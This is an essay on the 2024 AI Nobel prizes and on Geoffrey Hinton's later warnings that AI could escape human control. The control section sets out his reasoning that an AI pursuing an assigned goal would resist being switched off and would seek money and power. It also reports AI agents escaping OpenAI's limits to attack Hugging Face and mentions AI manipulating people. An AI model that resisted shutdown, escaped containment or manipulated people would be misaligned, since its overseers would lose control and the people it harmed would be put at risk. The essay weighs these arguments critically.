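The prize may still have been deserved, because the Nobels reward more than explanations. Ananthaswamy said in the debate report that they sometimes go to "very good engineering projects", such as lasers and PCR, a method of copying DNA. Both show that an invention can win, but physicists and chemists understood the principles behind them. Rothman gives a better precedent, Wilhelm Röntgen's discovery of X-rays, which won the first physics prize in 1901. Doctors were using X-rays long before quantum mechanics explained them.

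Bengt Nordén, a former chair of the chemistry committee, looks for a discovery that is useful, has great impact and makes further understanding possible. AlphaFold2 easily meets the first two standards, with more than two million users in 190 countries by the time of the award. Whether it meets the third is more debatable, but a tool can further understanding by giving other scientists protein structures to work with.

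### The takeover that stopped

The debate report said that computer science "seemed to be completing its Nobel take-over" when the chemistry prize, like the physics prize before it, went to AI research. If this was a forecast, it has not held so far, since none of the physics and chemistry prizes of the next two years went to AI.

*The Nobel Prize in Physics 2025* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2025) names John Clarke, Michel Devoret and John Martinis, who showed quantum effects in an electric circuit. One of Devoret's employers is Google Quantum AI, but the prize was for physics experiments, not machine learning. In chemistry, the academy (2025) honoured Susumu Kitagawa, Richard Robson and Omar Yaghi for metal–organic frameworks, crystals with large cavities that can capture gases or harvest water from desert air.

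Francis Halzen won the 2026 physics prize for his part in building IceCube, a detector made from a cubic kilometre of Antarctic ice, and in discovering high-energy neutrinos from far outside the solar system. He first proposed looking for neutrinos at the South Pole in 1988, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2026* (2026). Henri Kagan and Kenso Soai won the chemistry prize for work on asymmetric synthesis, which favours one of two mirror-image forms of a molecule. The Academy's *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2026* (2026) dates their main advances to between 1986 and 2003. The medicine prize was for optogenetics, which uses light to switch nerve cells on and off.

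Two years without an AI prize is only modest evidence about the future. Shoba (2026) points out in *The 2026 science Nobels went to decades-old discoveries* that the work behind all three 2026 prizes had waited two to four decades. AlphaFold2 waited four years. If the usual delay holds, most research done with modern AI won't come up for a prize until the 2040s, so many AI prizes could still come later.

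### What AI has done in research since

On the day of the chemistry award, Hassabis said it was "far too premature" to talk of AI being involved in all the prizes. He said people had to ask the question and develop the hypothesis, and that AI systems "can't do any of that", as Axios' *AI gets its Nobel moment* reported.

That is now out of date, at least for hypotheses. In 2025 James Zou of Stanford University and colleagues gave an AI system a published paper and its genetic data. The system found that certain immune cells in people with COVID-19 are more likely to swell as they die, which the paper hadn't covered.

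By July 2026 Yaghi, one of the 2025 chemistry laureates, described a much larger effect on his own laboratory. Grove (2026) reports in *Could an AI ever win a Nobel prize?* that Yaghi's team gave ChatGPT a page and a half on their crystal chemistry and the accuracy checks they needed. Most of the suggestions were obvious, but a few were things the team "would never have thought about". Within three rounds of experiments they had made a material more crystalline than any previously reported. This took two weeks, which Yaghi compared with ten years. People still chose the goal and ran the project, but the AI supplied ideas worth testing. Michael Levitt, a 2013 chemistry laureate, said that AI had gone from the level of a junior research assistant to that of a colleague.

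### A Nobel for an AI

These advances have led some researchers to ask whether an AI could earn a Nobel itself. Jenna Ahart takes up the question in another Nature article, which Scientific American reprinted with permission as *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?* and dates to 6 October 2025. Ahart points out that the 2024 prizes were for the science behind AI systems, not for discoveries made by them, a distinction that the talk of a takeover had blurred.

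An AI can't win a Nobel prize under the current rules, because only living people, organisations and institutions are eligible. The debate is about whether an AI could make a discovery good enough to win one. In 2016 Hiroaki Kitano, the chief executive of Sony AI, challenged researchers to build a system that could do this "fully or highly autonomously" by 2050. Ross King of the University of Cambridge, who helps to organise the challenge, thinks success is almost certain and could take 10 years or 50. Sam Rodriques, who runs the AI research laboratory FutureHouse, expects it by 2030 at the latest.

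Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI gave the most concrete reason for doubt. His team tested 57 AI agents and found that they completed specific scientific tasks about 70% of the time, but whole projects, from idea to report, only 1% of the time. Small failures add up quickly over a project. If a project had 13 independent steps and an agent succeeded at each 70% of the time, it would finish about 1% of projects. At 95% per step, it would finish about half. The low completion rate may therefore reflect the reliability of agents in 2025 more than any lasting limit.

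Other doubts, like the complaint about AlphaFold, are about understanding. Ahart describes a model that could predict a planet's orbit without learning the laws of physics behind it. Stefan Hell, a 2014 chemistry laureate, told Grove that a discoverer also has to recognise a finding's importance and show the world why it matters. He compared an unguided AI to the Vikings, who reached America without changing history. Hell's argument explains well why people get prizes, but it doesn't show that an AI could never judge the importance of its own results.

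Some scientists worry about the effects on research even if AI succeeds. Walter Gilbert, who won the chemistry prize in 1980, fears that researchers guided by the same models will converge on the same narrow questions. Levitt is enthusiastic but concedes that laboratories may take on fewer students and so train fewer future scientists.

Yaghi doesn't expect AI to become more important than people in prizewinning research during his lifetime. He thinks the hard part will be choosing the right questions as answers become easy to find, and that credit will go to whoever set up the system that found the answer. The chemistry prize has already credited people who built AlphaFold.

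## How Hinton used the prize to warn about AI

Hinton used the physics prize to warn people about AI, while other scientists argued over which field had won it. He had been giving such warnings since 2023, when he left Google to speak more freely about the risks. He worries that people will misuse AI, and that AI more intelligent than people will escape their control and take over, which he calls the "existential threat".

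### The day of the announcement

Adam Smith, who phones new laureates for the Nobel Prize website, interviewed Hinton on 8 October. In the interview, *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), Hinton compared AI with climate change. He said everybody knows that the answer to climate change is to stop burning carbon, but the political will is missing. He had no similar solution for AI, and he thought people had only the next few years to find out whether they could deal with the existential threat. He said governments could help by forcing the big companies to spend far more on safety research, so that firms like OpenAI couldn't neglect it.

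Smith asked about the Asilomar conferences, where biologists discussed the dangers of their own genetic research. Hinton thought they were a good model and was impressed that the scientists had managed to agree. He expected AI to be much harder, because it has many more practical uses than cloning and similar techniques.

Later that day he took questions at a press conference, which the University of Toronto's *In his words* summarises. He was convinced that AI would improve health care, but said no one knew whether people could control systems more intelligent than themselves. He wanted many of the best young researchers to work on safety, and governments to make large companies provide the computing power for it. Both requests were for research, which fits his view that nobody has a solution yet, but he didn't say how much money or computing power would be enough.

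### Nobel week in Stockholm

Hinton went into more detail on 6 December, in his recorded interview with Nobel Prize Outreach. He said the urgent risks come mostly from people misusing AI while they are still in charge of it. His examples included fake videos in elections, job losses that widen the gap between rich and poor, and new viruses that one "crazy person" could design. He said phishing attacks had risen by 1,200% in the previous year, probably largely because of language models. He also objected to companies releasing the weights of large models, because anyone can then retrain them for harmful purposes.

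Hinton worried less about bias than many other people do. A model trained on past parole decisions will copy any racism in them, but researchers can freeze its weights and measure how much it discriminates, whereas people behave differently once they realise someone is measuring them. He thought the goal should be systems much less biased than the ones they replace.

On the existential threat, Hinton guessed that there was a 50% chance of AI becoming smarter than people in 4 to 19 years. A year earlier he had said 5 to 20 years. He had only subtracted the year that had passed, so both ranges run from about 2028 to 2043. He added that it might take much longer. He regretted not worrying sooner, because he had always assumed that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) was a long way off.

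Hinton wasn't the only person to urge caution at the prize ceremony on 10 December. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing "short-term profits" in Nobel Prize acceptance speech* describes Astrid Söderbergh Widding, who chairs the board of the Nobel Foundation, turning from the year's peace prize, for work against nuclear weapons, to the physics prize. She said the atomic bomb is a reminder that basic research doesn't only do good once people apply it, but she still defended free fundamental research. Ellen Moons, who chaired the physics committee, said everyone shared the responsibility for using neural networks safely and ethically.

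Hinton's speech at the banquet that evening was three paragraphs long. He began with the benefits, which he thought would be wonderful if people shared them equally. He then listed harms that were already happening, such as divisive echo chambers and mass surveillance by authoritarian governments, and two that might come soon: terrible new viruses and weapons that choose their own victims. The last paragraph was about the existential threat. In it, he said there was now evidence, which he didn't describe, that companies chasing short-term profits would not put safety first. He hadn't made that charge in the October phone call.

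### The argument about control

Hinton's argument that AI poses an existential threat starts from the claim that it will become more intelligent than people. He told Nobel Prize Outreach that leading researchers disagree about when this will happen, but nearly all agree that it will, "unless of course we blow ourselves up".

He then points out that less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, a post about one of his podcast interviews, quotes him asking the host, Alex Kantrowitz, for examples of a much less smart thing controlling a much smarter one. Kantrowitz answered "Zero." Hinton usually allows one partial exception, a baby controlling its mother, but he says the difference in intelligence there is small and it took a lot of evolution to make that control possible.

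Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports Hinton's explanation of why an AI would try to take over: a system given one goal will work out other goals that help it reach the first. For example, if a company tells an AI to run a factory as cheaply as possible, the AI can't do that once someone switches it off. It therefore has a reason to prevent this, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. More money and more control over other systems would also help it. If people get in the way, the AI may come to treat them as an obstacle.

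Hinton thinks nobody knows exactly what a neural network will do, because its behaviour comes from its training data. He therefore rejects the argument that because people build these systems, they can build them to obey. He compares training to raising a child, which parents do partly by reward and punishment but mainly by example. For the same reason, he dislikes training chatbots on everything available, which he said includes the diaries of serial killers.

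Hinton told Nobel Prize Outreach that anyone who says everything will be fine is "crazy", and so is anyone who says AI will inevitably take over. Since nobody knows, he wants much more basic research into whether people can stay in control.

The weakest part of the argument is the appeal to examples. Less intelligent people often control more intelligent ones, as managers, generals and voters do, because power also depends on money, weapons, laws and numbers. Examples from the animal world are of limited use too, because no animal has ever designed and trained a more intelligent one. Hinton could fairly reply that the differences between people are tiny compared with the difference between people and a superintelligent AI, and that such an AI could talk people into handing over their other advantages. Fortune (2024) quotes him saying in 2023 that AI would be very good at manipulating people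 because it would have learned from every novel and everything Machiavelli wrote. The lack of examples is a good reason to worry, but it doesn't help much in estimating how likely a takeover is.

His claim that nobody knows how to keep control is much better supported, and it doesn't rest on his word alone. Evan Hubinger leads the alignment science team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he said in September 2026 that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Hubinger would probably know if there were one. Some people called his statement fear marketing ahead of the company's stock market listing, but admitting that it has no plan is an odd way for a company to sell its products.

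In August 2025 Hinton suggested a solution based on his own exception. Fortune (2025) reports that he wanted companies to give AI "maternal instincts", so that it would care about people even after it became much more capable than them. He argued that most such systems wouldn't want to lose the instinct, because they wouldn't want people to die. This approach would shape the AI's motives and largely give up on controlling it by force. It would need a reliable way to give a network a particular motive, and Hinton's own account of training suggests that nobody has one.

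### What the prize added

When Smith asked whether the prize would make a difference, Hinton said he hoped it would make him more credible when he says that language models really understand what they are saying. Linguists who follow Noam Chomsky think this is nonsense. Whether the models understand matters to the larger argument, because a system that only imitates understanding seems less likely to outwit people. By December Hinton expected more from the prize, saying of his warnings, "It will make people take me more seriously," in University of Toronto Mississauga's *As his public stature grows* (2024).

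Hinton also told BetaKit in October that the Nobel committee had recognised his advocacy for AI safety, but the official citation mentions only discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning. The prize was for research from the 1980s and added no evidence about what AI will do in the future.

The science writer Philip Ball immediately worried, in The New World, that the prize would seem to validate Hinton's "errant comments" on what AI can do and on its existential risks. He wrote that Nobels are notorious for conferring "undeserved guru status". Ball is right that a prize can't make a forecast more accurate. But he gave no reasons there to think Hinton is wrong, and his warning applies just as much to a laureate who says AI is safe.

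Hinton's expertise is most relevant to the parts of his argument about how neural networks learn and why their designers can't predict what they will do just by inspecting them. He has no special knowledge of how governments or companies will respond, and there is no data on AI takeovers because none has happened.

Hinton's record as a forecaster is mixed. Most AI researchers once told him that neural networks would never work, and he was right to ignore them. But Robert Wright, who interviewed him in 1983, doubts that even Hinton fully saw then where the approach would lead. In a book excerpt in Fortune (2026), Wright writes that today's language models were only vaguely implicit in Hinton's ideas. Hinton advises young researchers to keep an unpopular idea until they find out why it's wrong, and he describes himself as very good at ignoring what other people say. He also concedes that most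 such ideas turn out to be wrong, so his success with neural networks isn't much of a reason to believe his next unpopular idea.

The prize made Hinton more famous. By December 2024, strangers were asking him for selfies, and a flight attendant had announced his presence over the intercom. He had also been invited to discuss with Nobel peace laureates whether AI should decide when to launch nuclear weapons. He thinks it should not. It's harder to tell whether the prize made people believe him. He was already well known for his warnings, and AI improved so quickly over the next two years that many people would probably have grown more worried anyway. The warning that drew the most attention in September 2026 came from Jacob Coxon, a researcher without a Nobel who was leaving Anthropic. He accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million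 views.

Journalists covered Hinton's warnings unevenly. On 10 October 2024, Fortune ran an article about his fears of losing control of AI. Scientific American's report on the debate, published the same day, doesn't mention those fears. But it is a single article on a different question, so it doesn't show that Nature ignored them.

### The 10% to 20% estimate

Since the prize, Hinton has become known for estimating the chance that AI will take over. In April 2025, according to Fortune, he put it at 10% to 20%. He called this a "wild guess" and believed that experts could agree only that the chance was very likely between 1% and 99%. In a discussion summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he put the chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years at 20% and described such figures as "just gut feelings".

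Hinton's estimate isn't very stable, because it has variously covered a takeover, catastrophic harm and the death of everyone, over periods from a decade to no stated limit. On 9 September 2026 the BBC's Newsnight asked him about Coxon's claim that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within ten years. The Chinese news site ifeng, in *'Godfather of AI' Hinton* (2026), reports that he found 10% not unreasonable, said nobody knew how to make a proper estimate, and called 1% silly. If nobody can make a proper estimate, it's hard to see how he can rule out 1%. He also said that he used to think such a disaster was 30 to 50 years away, later 10 to 20, and now thinks it is perhaps 10 or less.

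Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of AI takeover is also more optimistic than his argument. He thinks less intelligent beings almost never control more intelligent ones, so if AI smarter than people is almost certain to come, a takeover should be likely. His estimate instead leaves an 80% to 90% chance that people avoid one.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked the estimate later that month on Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he said (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). Huang thinks such forecasts do harm, for instance by scaring young people away from college. He is right that the figure didn't come from research, but Hinton had said much the same on CNN in August.

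Huang went too far when he claimed that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong, since neural networks did work. His radiology example is stronger. Dong Jing reports in *AI "doomsday talk" goes too far* that Huang thinks AI has increased demand for radiologists, whose jobs Hinton had expected it to eliminate. Hinton has predicted change too early for radiologists and too late for superintelligence, so his past errors don't show whether his current predictions are too early or too late.

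Huang told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero, according to *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026). His prediction covers a much shorter period than most of Hinton's figures, so both men could be right. But Hinton calls that kind of certainty crazy, and Huang's company profits from fast growth in AI.

Huang and Hinton's real disagreement is over whether controlling AI is an ordinary engineering problem. Huang argues that AI is software with an objective and no will of its own, and that engineers can isolate it in sandboxes, which are closed environments for running programs safely. But Hinton's argument doesn't depend on AI having a will, only on it pursuing its objective competently. Reliable sandboxes would address his concern, but Constantin (2026) notes in *'We're creating alien beings'* that AI agents had already escaped OpenAI's limits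 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This escape shows that a leading laboratory hadn't yet managed containment, though it doesn't prove that containment is impossible.

Hinton replied in the Guardian on 13 October. He said he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. With AI, he said, there is no second chance. The comparison is a good way to explain why a rough estimate can be enough to act on. Even a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million deaths on average. However, anyone can invent a 1% chance of disaster, so the number needs some evidence behind it. The escaped agents and Hubinger's admission are stronger evidence for Hinton's case than his gut feeling. The comparison also fits his own policy poorly, because refusing to board the bus would mean giving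 up AI altogether, which he doesn't want.

### What he wants governments to do

Hinton briefed US senators at the Capitol on 16 September 2026. He came away slightly more optimistic, though he realised that the senators who attended were the ones already worried about AI. *Hinton's Latest Interview* (2026), on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, describes an interview on 6 October in which he backed an idea from the briefing. Companies would have to prove an advanced AI system safe before releasing it, as drug companies do with a new medicine. He thought there might be only one or two years left to prepare. He also said AI can't be stopped and is too useful to refuse. He had recently given GPT an algorithm he thought of 30 years ago, and within minutes it designed an experiment, ran the code and reported the results, work that used to take about a week.

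On the day of the prize in 2024, Hinton wanted governments to make companies pay for research. He now wants governments to be able to block a product, which goes well beyond that. His position is also closer to Huang's than their quarrel suggests. Dina (2026) reports in *'Don't ship the product'* that Huang thinks laboratories shouldn't release models they can't control, and that he supports auditors. Huang also says that Nvidia spends 80% of its research and development effort on checking its designs, while AI laboratories spend about 80% on new capabilities and should gradually reverse this. He and Hinton differ mainly over who decides whether to release a product. A laboratory that decides for itself has a strong commercial reason to think it is in control, which is a good argument for letting governments block a release, as Hinton wants.

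On the day of his Guardian interview, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, joined about 400 scientists in signing an open letter. According to Constantin, the signatories want an international organisation to decide how securely developers must contain models with hacking skills, and to keep a record of failures. This request is narrower than a general ban and easier to check. A public record of failures would also let Hinton and Huang argue from evidence instead of guesses.

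Hinton's tone darkened in November. TechRadar took the title of *'It might be that we would have been better off never developing it'* from one of his remarks. Others were worried too. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, which Field (2026) covered in *'Sock puppets'*, he shared the stage with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and turn out safe. By September, Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). His change of mind is probably stronger evidence than another warning from Hinton, because he used to be more optimistic.

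Later that month Hinton told Channel 4 News that there was a "significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity. Kennedy (2026) writes in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* that Hinton wants to slow development and wasn't persuaded by Anthropic's argument that it must continue in case China gets there first. Hinton said people were making far too little effort to work out "how we can share the planet with a super-intelligent AI". On the morning of the prize, he had asked how people would keep control.
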